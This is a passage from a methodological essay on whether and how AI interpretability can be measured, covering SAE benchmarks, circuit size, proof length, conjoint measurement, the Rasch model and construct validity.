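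They applied this test to nine SAEBench metrics, using published SAEs for Gemma. A random metric would contradict the expected order in 50% of the relevant pairs. For one common design, automated interpretation contradicted it in 89% of pairs, sparse probing in 35%, and a metric for split concepts in 44%, so the last two agreed weakly with the theory. For another design, every metric except the one for split concepts disagreed with the theory.

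The test is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The theorem is about the best possible SAE within each set of limits, and ordinary training does not minimise mixing. An SAE that uses fewer features than another and also makes smaller errors may just be better trained, which would also make its features clearer. The 89% shows that automated interpretation favours such SAEs, but not that it is wrong to do so. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that their strongest theoretical results depend on a simplified model.

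*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without using a language model as a judge, with more encouraging results. It uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, written by GPT-4.1. The score adds the largest difference in any feature's activity between the two stories of a pair to the amount by which the most distinctive feature departs from its usual activity across all the stories. This sum put 70.1% of pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's interpretability score, where guessing would get 50%. Subtracting a penalty based on sparsity raised agreement to 77.3% and the rank correlation to 0.71.

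Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement on the same 48 SAEs, so agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. Even so, two quite different procedures rank a varied set of SAEs similarly, which would be surprising if SAEBench's score were mostly noise. They still order more than a fifth of the pairs differently. CE-Bench also approximates SAEBench's score with less computation, so where that score is wrong, agreeing with it more closely would not improve CE-Bench.

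### What the scores can order

Researchers can defensibly use these metrics to rank SAEs under narrow conditions. The SAEs' scores have to come from the same pipeline and differ by more than the smallest reliable difference. The claim should also name the metric, as in "this SAE does better than that one on sae-probes with five features". Sae-probes has the best record of the metrics that Chanin audited. Its scores differed across the four very different SAEs by five to seven times as much as they fluctuated during training, compared with about twice as much for automated interpretation. If two SAEs are variants of the same design, most of the metrics can't support a ranking, and a researcher should report a tie.

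Ranking language models by their SAEs' scores is much harder to defend. Chanin repeated the noise measurements on SAEs for other models, and the averages can be set side by side:

| SAE for | sae-probes, 5 features | Sparse probing, 5 features | Automated interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.800 | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.785 | 0.869 | 0.860 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.724 | 0.822 | 0.868 |

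A different model ranks first in each column. GPT-2's lead over Llama on automated interpretation is within the noise, but its lead over Gemma is larger than the noise, as are the gaps between first and second place in the other two columns. The reversal between the first two columns is especially problematic because both metrics measure how well a few features capture a labelled concept.

Chanin did not intend these figures to compare models. The SAEs come from different collections, differ in size and read different layers. A second SAE for the same layer of Gemma, with a quarter as many features, scored 0.820 on automated interpretation instead of 0.839. A fair comparison of the three models would require at least SAEs of the same design, with comparable sizes, layers and training, and the result would hold only for that design.

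## From a ranking to amounts

A ranking can support the claim that model A is more interpretable than model B, but not that it is much more interpretable, or twice as interpretable. Success rates give a number for each model, but which of two gaps is larger can depend on the scale. Suppose auditors correctly predict 50% of model W's answers, 60% of X's, 90% of Y's and 97% of Z's. In percentage points, X's lead over W is larger than Z's lead over Y, at 10 against 7. But statisticians often convert a rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale Z's lead is larger, at 1.28 against 0.41. The auditors' error rate also falls proportionally more between Y and Z, by 70%, than between W and X, by 20%.

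Both scales put the four models in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever the success rate rises. The order alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either scale. Comparing the sizes of the leads requires more facts about the models. Those facts could come from combining objects, as when rods are laid end to end to measure length, or from finding how much of one factor makes up for a loss in another.

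### What adding requires

Otto Hölder published a version of the axioms that give rods a ratio scale in 1901, for any property that adds up. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give a similar modern list: weak order, *monotonicity* (if x ≽ y and w ≽ z, then x ∘ w ≽ y ∘ z), *associativity* (grouping makes no difference), *positivity* (a combination is larger than either of its parts), *restricted solvability* (the set contains small enough objects) and the *Archimedean condition* (enough copies of any object together exceed any other object). All of these except solvability must hold wherever an additive scale exists, so a clear failure of any of the others rules the scale out.

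Whole models have no obvious operation corresponding to ∘, the joining of rods. Circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, look more promising because one can combine the parts needed for two tasks and count them.

### Counting the parts of a circuit

In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

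They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could do the task to a fixed standard while every other node stayed frozen at its average value. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two of these nodes. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the 20 edge counts, and lower is better. A geometric mean multiplies the 20 numbers and takes the 20th root, so halving a small edge count improves the score as much as halving a large one.

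Circuit sizes can be compared fairly only at equal performance, since one can always make a circuit smaller by letting it do its task worse. Gao and colleagues therefore compared a sparse and an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about equally well overall, and pruned their circuits to the same error on each task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

The number of edges is a valid count, but it adds up only when circuits share no edges. If one circuit has 9 edges and another has 20, they have 29 together when they share none and 24 when they share five. A circuit combined with itself is no larger, which violates positivity. Narens and Luce describe a similar case in probability, where the chance of "A or B" is the sum of the two chances only if A and B can't both happen. The theory can accommodate this by defining ∘ only for objects that don't overlap.

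Real circuits overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object from an image classifier. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the model's nodes, and 2.66% of the model's nodes appeared in at least 90% of the circuits. Two circuits together therefore tend to be smaller than the sum of their separate sizes, and an auditor who has understood one has less work to do on the next.

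Zhang's results also show that the choice of what to count can reverse the order. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the classifier's weights and retrained what was left. The circuits of these pruned models were about 3 and 9 times smaller than the original model's when measured in weights, but slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, when measured in nodes. Converting from feet to metres never changes which of two rods is longer, so weights and nodes can't be two units for one quantity. Zhang prefers nodes because they are what a reader has to interpret, but a reader who has to trace connections might prefer weights.

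The method used to find a circuit also affects the count of its parts. Zhang had to compare circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. Zhang also had to stop the network from amplifying the few nodes that remained, because this amplification made the pruned models' circuits look smaller than they should have. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main results of Gao and colleagues, and presents evidence that their pruning method can "find" circuits that were not really present in the original model. A small number of edges in such a circuit would be a result of the search method, not a property of the original model.

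### From size to understanding

If these problems were solved and everybody agreed on how to count, size would have a ratio scale, but interpretability might still be only ordinal, as with Billa's counts of coefficients. If interpretability is 1 divided by size, a circuit with 10 edges is 16 times as interpretable as one with 160. If it is 1 divided by the square of the size, the smaller circuit is 256 times as interpretable. Both formulas rank smaller circuits higher, so we can't infer from "16 times smaller" how much more interpretable the sparse models are.

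Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that small circuits could be understood, they spent about a researcher-day on each of three. In one, the model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is direct evidence of understanding, which counting edges could not have provided.

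Working times can be added. If studying one circuit takes three hours and studying another afterwards takes two, the whole job takes five. "Auditors needed half as long" is therefore a meaningful statement on a ratio scale, as long as it names the auditors and the standard they had to reach. But converting that ratio of times into "twice as interpretable" again requires choosing a formula. Comparisons with sparse models also have limited scope for now. According to Gao and colleagues, these models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

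### Bits and proofs

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a mechanism down in some fixed code. As with edges, the lengths of two unrelated descriptions add, but if the mechanisms share a part, the second description can refer back to the first, so the total is smaller than the sum. Description length also depends on the code. Attaching a translator program converts a description from one programming language to another and adds at most a fixed number of bits. If descriptions of 1,000 and 2,000 bits both grow by 500, the second goes from twice as long as the first to 1.67 times as long.

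Description length can also increase as circuit size decreases. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of bits needed to state which weights are nonzero is roughly the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. Specifying the position of one weight takes about 26.6 bits in a model with 100 million weights and 29.9 bits in a model with a billion. So if a model grows while its number of nonzero weights stays the same, its description gets longer. But when Gao and colleagues enlarged their models this way, the circuits got smaller.

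In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure understanding by the length of a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves such a bound without any knowledge of how the model works, but that knowledge makes a shorter proof possible. These models attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, and the order of the inputs hardly matters. A proof can therefore cover many inputs at once by assuming the worst case for the details.

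Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies. The table shows four of them, with proof length counted in arithmetic operations. *Unexplained dimensions* measure how much of the model's behaviour the proof must treat as arbitrary. Both figures are rounded to the nearest power of 2.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
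| Split the model into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the structure inside the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention step | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. Shorter proofs generally went with fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that they draw on understanding. But the two measures change by different amounts. Between the second row and the third, the proof becomes about 16 times shorter while the unexplained dimensions only halve. Between the third and the fourth, the two measures move in opposite directions.

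A proof's length means little unless the accuracy it guarantees is also fixed. A proof that accuracy is at least zero needs no operations, and two strategies that each took about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70.2% and 34.9%. Each operation count is also an average over the models, so it describes a strategy for using what researchers know rather than any one model. Comparing two models by proof length would require the shortest proof of the same guarantee for each, and any proof found so far gives only an upper limit on that length.

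### Trading models against auditors

In 1940, most members of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science accepted Campbell's objection that psychology had no operation like joining rods. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't need such an operation. Their theory of *conjoint measurement* starts from a ranking of combinations of two factors. Narens and Luce give the example of an animal that chooses between different amounts of food that arrive after different delays.

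For interpretability, the two factors could be the model and the team that audits it. Suppose novices do exactly as well on model A as experts do on model B, and exactly as well on B as experts do on model C. The experts' advantage over novices then offsets both the drop in interpretability from A to B and the drop from B to C. If that advantage is the same size in both cases, the two drops are equal. Repeating this would produce a series of models equally spaced in interpretability, much as copies of a short rod mark off equal lengths.

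The axioms state when this reasoning is sound. Here (a, p) denotes the result when team p audits model a. The results must form a weak order and satisfy four further conditions.

- *Independence*: if one model does at least as well as another with one team, it does so with every team, and the order of the teams is likewise the same for every model.
- *Double cancellation*: if (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p).
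- *Solvability*: for any result (b, q) and any team p, some model a gives the same result with p. A weaker version requires this only if some models do better than (b, q) with p and others do worse.
- *Archimedean condition*: enough equal steps, however small, cover the gap between any two models.

Given these axioms, there are functions f for models and g for teams such that

(a, p) ≽ (b, q) exactly when f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(q).

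Any pair of functions that can replace f and g has the form αf + β and αg + γ, with the same positive α in both. Models and teams therefore have interval scales with a common unit. This makes statements such as "Z leads Y by three times as much as X leads W" meaningful, which settles what counts as a large lead.

"Twice as interpretable" is still meaningless, because β can move the zero anywhere. Multiplying instead of adding does not help. Replacing f and g by e^f and e^g turns the sums into products of positive numbers, but Narens and Luce show that such numbers can be raised to any positive power and still represent the same order. For example, if one model scores twice as high as another, squaring the scores makes the ratio four.

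Independence is demanding enough. Lalor and Guo's formula violates it, since the order of the two revenue tasks depends on who is learning them.

### A table that passes and one that fails

Suppose three teams audit three models, and each cell gives the share of questions the team answers correctly.

| | Novices | Trained staff | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Model B | 45% | 65% | 75% |
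| Model C | 30% | 50% | 67% |

Independence holds because A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C in every column, and the percentages rise along every row. The test of double cancellation uses cases where a better team makes up for a harder model. Trained staff do better on C than novices do on B (50% against 45%), and experts do better on B than trained staff do on A (75% against 70%). If skill and difficulty add together, experts must also do better on C than novices do on A, and they do (67% against 60%).

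The models can therefore have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the teams scores of 0, 3 and 6. Adding each model's score to each team's score gives nine sums, which are in the same order as the nine percentages.

| | Novices (0) | Trained staff (3) | Experts (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (4) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Model B (2) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Model C (0) | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Now suppose that experts had answered only 55% of the questions about C, with everything else unchanged. Independence still holds, but double cancellation fails, because experts on C now do worse than novices on A. No scores can fit this table. The two earlier comparisons require

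f(C) + g(trained) > f(B) + g(novices)

f(B) + g(experts) > f(A) + g(trained).

Adding the inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives f(C) + g(experts) > f(A) + g(novices), which the table contradicts. Converting the percentages to log-odds, or to any other scale that preserves their order, would not remove the contradiction. Perhaps C has some hidden feature that expertise does little to uncover. The models still have a clear ranking, but this table gives no common unit for the distances between them.

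Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Ignoring ties, 42 orders of the nine cells respect this ranking of the models and teams, and 36 of them pass double cancellation, so an order drawn at random from the 42 would pass six times out of seven. Only nine of the 36 pairs of cells bear on the question, because only nine compare a better team on a harder model with a worse team on an easier one. Larger tables allow stricter tests, including further cancellation conditions. If each percentage came from 100 questions, both the gap between 55% and 60% and the failure of the test could easily be due to chance.

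A small table also doesn't determine the amounts. Model A could score 3.5 or 4.5 instead of 4 without changing the order of the nine sums. At 3.5, A's lead over B is smaller than B's lead over C, and at 4.5 it is larger. The solvability axiom removes this ambiguity by requiring exact matches, which establish which steps are equal. A regulator with ten commercial models can't expect exact matches between them. It would be easier to vary the auditors' time and find how many hours on model B give the same result as ten hours on model A. If no amount of time or skill made up for the difference between two models, the Archimedean condition would fail, and no finite number of steps would reach the harder model.

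None of the interpretability studies described so far tested double cancellation, so nobody knows whether real models and auditors would pass.

### The Rasch model

Psychometricians usually reach an interval scale by another path. They assume a formula for the chance of success and check whether the data fit it. The simplest formula is the one the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960. In the notation for exams, with θ for a student's ability and β for a question's difficulty,

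ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β,

where P is the chance of a correct answer. For auditing, θ could be a team's skill and β a model's difficulty. At difficulty 0, people with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 succeed 27%, 50% and 73% of the time, as Vessonen, in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, calculates in a table that satisfies both independence and double cancellation. Since the formula is a simple difference of two terms, any table it generates exactly will do so.

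If the Rasch model holds, log-odds are the right scale for the puzzle about models W to Z, and Z's lead over Y is 3.2 times X's lead over W. Psychometricians often use the bell curve instead of Rasch's formula, which would make the ratio 2.4. In principle, an auditing table could show which scale is right, because the gap between two models should be the same for every team only on the right scale.

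The Rasch model assumes more than conjoint measurement does, because it fixes in advance the scale on which effects add, while conjoint measurement derives that scale from the data. In the table that passed, model A's lead over B in log-odds is 0.61 for novices, 0.23 for trained staff and 0.64 for experts. Taken at face value, these figures don't fit the Rasch model, which requires the same lead for every group, even though additive scores exist for the table.

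### Does a good fit show that a property is a quantity?

In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) argues that psychometrics depends on the hypothesis that some psychological attributes are quantitative, and that this hypothesis has never been critically tested. Michell adds that the field avoids the question by accepting Stevens's definition of measurement, which counts assigning numbers by any rule as measurement. The same criticism applies to an interpretability researcher who averages scores without asking whether equal differences in score represent equal differences in interpretability.

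Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept much of this for older test theory but not for the Rasch model and its relatives. They describe the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. Real data require this allowance because noisy answers will violate exact axioms even when the underlying structure is additive. Researchers routinely test such models and often reject them. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that no fit test isolates the assumption of quantity, since each also tests other assumptions, for example that a single trait drives all the answers and that the curve has the right shape. They reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

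Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, is unpersuaded, partly because of how people build tests. They typically start with a pool of questions and discard those that fit badly, and almost any model will fit if they discard enough. Someone who assembled auditing tasks this way would get a good fit to the Rasch model but little evidence about interpretability.

If luck played no part, a team would always succeed on models below its level and always fail on models above it. Every success rate would be 0 or 100%, and the results would show only the order of teams and models. The Rasch model thus gets its distances from how often luck produces an unexpected result. Michell finds it paradoxical that better observation should destroy the measurement, and compares this to a planetary system that astronomers can see only through haze.

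The argument doesn't prove that the distances are unreal, but it is a reason to seek other evidence. Auditors could record how long each team takes to find a correct answer, because times would still differ if luck disappeared. Michell asks for tests of the comparisons that depend on additivity, like the nine in the table above, rather than tests of overall fit. Michell also asks for a theory of why one problem needs, say, double the ability of another. Circuit size could become part of such a theory for interpretability if someone showed how effort grows with it.

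Vessonen argues that psychometrics and representational theory are each incomplete without the other. A representation theorem depends on its axioms and provides no evidence that they hold for any real property. A test of fit provides such evidence but doesn't explain why a good fit justifies claims about differences. Together, they support treating data that fit the Rasch model as evidence for an interval scale, because the model implies the cancellation axioms and the axioms imply such a scale. Vessonen grants that a good fit isn't conclusive, since estimation methods and fit tests have weaknesses and a fit test checks several assumptions at once.

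This is a modest conclusion, and Michell's objection mostly concerns how strong the evidence for it is. The evidence would be weak if the test's designers had discarded inconvenient tasks, but considerably stronger if they had chosen the tasks in advance, kept all of them, and reported the informative comparisons separately.

Even when the model fits perfectly, the scale of its scores depends partly on convention. Perrier lists a hypothetical capability score from a model of this family as an example of an interval scale in AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that researchers disagree on this point. Some defend statements such as "this student's odds of success are twice that student's". Others reply that one can transform the fitted scores with any increasing function and adjust the formula so that it predicts exactly the same answers.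 The statement about odds is meaningful because it concerns observable frequencies, but treating equal differences in θ as equal differences in ability depends on choosing a formula in which ability and difficulty add.

Rasch methods have shown that an order can stay nearly the same while the distances change. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments using a ten-question hate speech survey that its designers had calibrated on people. They added terms to the Rasch formula for each rater's severity and for the steps between answers. The comments came out in nearly the same order whether scored from the language models' ratings or from people's, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the language models' scale than on the human one. For some of these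 questions, the answer options didn't work as an ordered series, although the language models largely agreed with one another. Language models now do much of the scoring of explanations, so the same could happen to interpretability. A language model and a human panel might agree on which of two AI models is easier to understand but disagree about how much easier it is.

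## Whether interpretability is one property or several

The Rasch model gives every AI model a single difficulty, assuming that one property makes models easy or hard to understand. But evaluators can score a model in many ways, such as testing how well readers predict its answers, measuring how much of its behaviour an explanation covers, or checking whether repeated analyses agree. These scores might all reflect one property, as three thermometers in a room all reflect its temperature. Or they might measure separate properties that share a name, in which case a model would have no overall level of interpretability.

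Psychologists and sociologists face the same question about intelligence and socioeconomic status. They call such a property a *construct*, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from observable *indicators*. Perrier treats interpretability as a construct too.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social sciences' methods for testing constructs to computer science. They separate a construct from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns observations into a score, and argue that many harms come from confusing the two. For example, software in the US healthcare system was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it used the predicted cost of their care to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one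 such model selected were Black.

### Tests of construct validity

A score has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it, four of which matter most here.

- *Content validity*: the score covers all the relevant aspects of the construct and nothing else.
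- *Convergent validity*: the score correlates with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
- *Discriminant validity*: the score correlates with measures of other constructs only as much as the constructs themselves are related.
- *Predictive validity*: the score predicts things that should go with the construct and that did not go into the score.

Suppose someone measures interpretability by how well readers predict a model's answers. Readers should also be able to find faults planted in the models that score high. The score should not simply track the models' size or accuracy, and it should predict something useful, such as how quickly engineers repair a newly discovered error.

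A measurement must also be reliable, which means that repeating it should give the same result if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who got 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the scores probably measured something else.

Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts arrests as crimes. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that do the same, even though all of them would count false arrests and miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Two interpretability metrics could likewise agree because the same language model grades the explanations for both. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies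 Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, a sensible step before relying on their grades as evidence that two metrics measure the same property.

The tests assume that everyone has the same construct in mind. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debates about mathematical definitions of fairness are really debates about what fairness is, and therefore about values. The same confusion can arise with interpretability. A measure of Lipton's simulatability may correlate poorly with a measure of decomposability, but this would not count against either, because they measure different properties. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of a contested construct they are measuring.

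### Causes and components

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, compares two ways in which a construct can relate to its indicators. A *reflective* construct causes them:

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

Here ξ is the construct and xᵢ is one of its indicators. The loading λᵢ is the strength of the construct's effect on that indicator, and δᵢ covers everything else that affects it, including error. In Edwards's example, the construct is how much autonomy employees feel they have at work, which influences their responses to questionnaire items such as "Making my own decisions".

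A *formative* construct results from combining its indicators:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

The weights γ determine how much each indicator contributes to the construct η, and ζ is the part of the construct that the indicators leave out. Without ζ, the construct is a weighted sum of the indicators. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, since wealth and education raise a person's status rather than result from it.

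Reflective indicators should correlate because they have a common cause. They are also interchangeable, so dropping one makes the measurement less precise but does not change the construct. Formative indicators need not correlate, and dropping one removes part of the construct. Kruasom (2026) writes in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that changing the indicators or weights of a composite changes both its value and its meaning.

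An invented example with two models shows why this matters for a ranking. All scores are out of 100.

| Indicator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' success at predicting answers | 80 | 70 |
| Share of behaviour that the explanation covers | 60 | 66 |
| Agreement between repeated analyses | 46 | 74 |
| Average of the top two indicators | 70 | 68 |
| Average of all three indicators | 62 | 70 |

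Model A scores higher on the two-indicator average, but Model B scores higher once the average includes agreement between analyses. If interpretability is formative, both rankings are correct because each uses a different definition of "interpretability", and more data would not help to choose between them. If interpretability is reflective, the two averages estimate the same quantity, so at most one ranking is right, and adding more good indicators should eventually show which.

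Indicators with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Edwards shows that the variation in a formative construct depends on both the weight of each indicator and how much it varies. If two unrelated indicators have equal weights and standard deviations of 20 and 2, the one that varies more accounts for 99% of the variance in their sum. An index built from them would rank models almost entirely by that indicator.

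### The case against formative constructs

Organisational researchers have argued for decades about whether a concept with several dimensions, such as job satisfaction or leadership, is one property or several. *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs* (Law, Wong and Mobley, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of such concepts. A *latent* construct underlies its dimensions, an *aggregate* construct is an algebraic function of them, and a *profile* construct consists of different combinations of characteristics. Interpretability could be any of these. As a profile construct, it would sort models into types, such as "easy to predict but hard to repair", without necessarily ranking them.

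A related mistake is to study one dimension and draw conclusions about the whole. Wong, Law and Huang, in *On the importance of conducting construct-level analysis for multidimensional constructs*, found that many management researchers had done this. The finding that units in larger vision models are no easier to understand, for instance, concerns one indicator. Unless that indicator represents the others, the finding does not show that interpretability as a whole fails to improve with size.

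Edwards concludes that researchers should abandon formative measurement, partly because its scores are ambiguous. A survey that asked managers for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness would be badly designed, since a middling rating could mean average on all three or excellent on one and poor on another. Collecting three separate ratings and then merging them creates the same ambiguity.

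Another reason is that data on a formative construct's indicators can't determine how to weight them. Researchers have to add at least two measures that the construct is supposed to affect, directly or indirectly, and the weights depend on which measures they add. Readers' predictions might get most of the weight if researchers chose repair time and audit cost, while causal tests might get most of it if they chose measures of how well inspectors detect deception. The same indicators would then form two different constructs, both called interpretability.

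Edwards also objects that the formative equation has no term for error in the indicators, although every real score contains some error. And if a construct is made of its indicators, they cannot cause it, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.

*Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, 2007) is only slightly milder in its criticism, recommending reflective measures whenever possible. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reports that most authors now side with the critics, and names Bollen and Diamantopoulos as exceptions.

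A reflective construct requires a stronger assumption, however. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that measurement models of this type are coherent only if the hidden variable really exists. On this view, someone who explains a set of scores by an AI model's "interpretability" is making a claim about something in the AI model that could be false.

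Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress many scores into a few, can't show that the scores have a common cause, because it always produces a first component whether or not they do. Borsboom (2006) points out that it is a formative model. Component scores are calculated from the original scores, much as a total is calculated from a column of numbers, so they can't explain why the original scores came out as they did.

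### Composites with a stated purpose

These objections are strongest against researchers who treat a composite as a hidden cause, but many composites are built without that assumption. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or an authority decides which criteria make up the construct. It gives the example of professional accreditation. A profession can require both an examination and supervised practice without supposing that an underlying "accreditedness" causes people to complete them.

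A composite can also fit some concepts better. *Understanding sexual harassment using aggregate construct models* presents evidence that aggregate models match definitions of sexual harassment more closely than the usual models do, and that switching models can change the conclusions. Kruasom adds that the same label can require different models in different contexts, depending on its definition and purpose.

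An interpretability index could be legitimate on these terms. A hospital might combine readers' predictions with coverage to estimate how many hours its staff will need to review a model. It could then check the estimates against real reviews and change the weights if the estimates were wrong. It would have to publish the indicators and weights, and would have no grounds to use the index for another purpose, such as predicting whether staff will notice deception. Edwards's objections about ambiguity and error would still apply, so the separate scores should appear next to the total.

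Edwards suggests two alternatives. Researchers can measure each dimension with several reflective indicators of its own. If the construct is only a label for its dimensions, they can instead drop it and study how the dimensions jointly relate to outcomes. The second seems preferable for most research on interpretability because it shows which dimension is responsible for a result.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

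In a large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They argue that researchers cannot currently compare methods because each kind has its own metrics. Much of the framework uses *intervention effects*, the changes in a network's behaviour when a researcher replaces the activity of some of its components, as Mueller and colleagues did to test circuits.

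| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the intervention effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
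| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost when the components' activity is replaced |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's success at predicting the model |

Even within a single dimension, two measures can give different results without either being wrong. Within causal validity, necessity is the share of performance that the model loses without a given set of components, and sufficiency is the share that it keeps when only those components work normally. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit, either of which can do the whole task. Each copy then has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Averaging these to 0.5 would wrongly suggest that each copy is half responsible for the task.

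Barez and colleagues hold that no single dimension is enough and that a strong method should do well on all five. That requirement doesn't imply that the five have a common cause, and they are clearly not interchangeable. They also warn that current practice can reward explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful, which would be unlikely if understandability and faithfulness always went together. An overall verdict based on the five would therefore be an aggregate or a profile. Individual dimensions might still be reflective, since people's success at predicting a model and at repairing it, for example, could both result from how well they understand it.

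Stability differs from the other four because it is, in Jacobs and Wallach's terms, a kind of reliability, so it concerns the quality of the measurement rather than the property being measured. A method might produce the same misleading diagram on every run. If an evaluator averaged its scores for stability and faithfulness, the high stability would partly offset the low faithfulness.

Evaluators also use some of the same experiments to measure attribution faithfulness and causal validity, including replacing components' activity and swapping it between inputs. A high correlation between their scores might only reflect these shared experiments.

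Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, and do not propose a total score, which is close to Edwards's advice. They acknowledge that other metrics might be appropriate, that cutoffs may lack a theoretical basis and that a method's results can depend on the task. Like the metrics for sparse autoencoders, their framework rates interpretability methods rather than AI models, so a low completeness score might only mean that the method suits the model poorly.

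### What a common factor would look like

Whether one property lies behind several scores is partly a question about correlations. Suppose evaluators apply the same method to many models and record four scores for each: attribution faithfulness, causal validity, readers' success at predicting the model and engineers' success at repairing it. If a single factor produces all four, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on standardised scores, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings:

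| | Causal validity | Prediction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Causal validity | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Prediction | | | 0.42 |

These numbers have a pattern that evaluators can test. The four scores can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the same result:

0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 ≈ 0.30.

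Such a test needs at least four indicators. Edwards notes that with only three, a single-factor model has just enough free parameters to fit the data perfectly.

Positive correlations between measures of interpretability are not enough to show that it is a single property. Suppose attribution faithfulness and causal validity correlate at 0.7, prediction and repair also correlate at 0.7, and every other correlation is 0.2. If a single factor explained these correlations, then splitting the four measures into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give the same product for all three possible splits. The products are instead 0.49, 0.04 and 0.04. More likely, there are two factors, one for how well the method traces a model's mechanisms and one for how well people use the results. A model could then be high on one and only average on the other.

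Passing the test wouldn't prove that a common factor exists. Kruasom warns that shared methods or direct effects between indicators can produce similar patterns. If one language model graded all four scores, its leniency towards certain writing styles could look like a common factor. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) also list systems whose observable parts affect one another as an alternative to a reflective construct. For example, accurate information about a model's mechanism might help engineers repair the model, and they might learn to predict its behaviour by repairing it. The scores would then rise together even though no single property caused them all.

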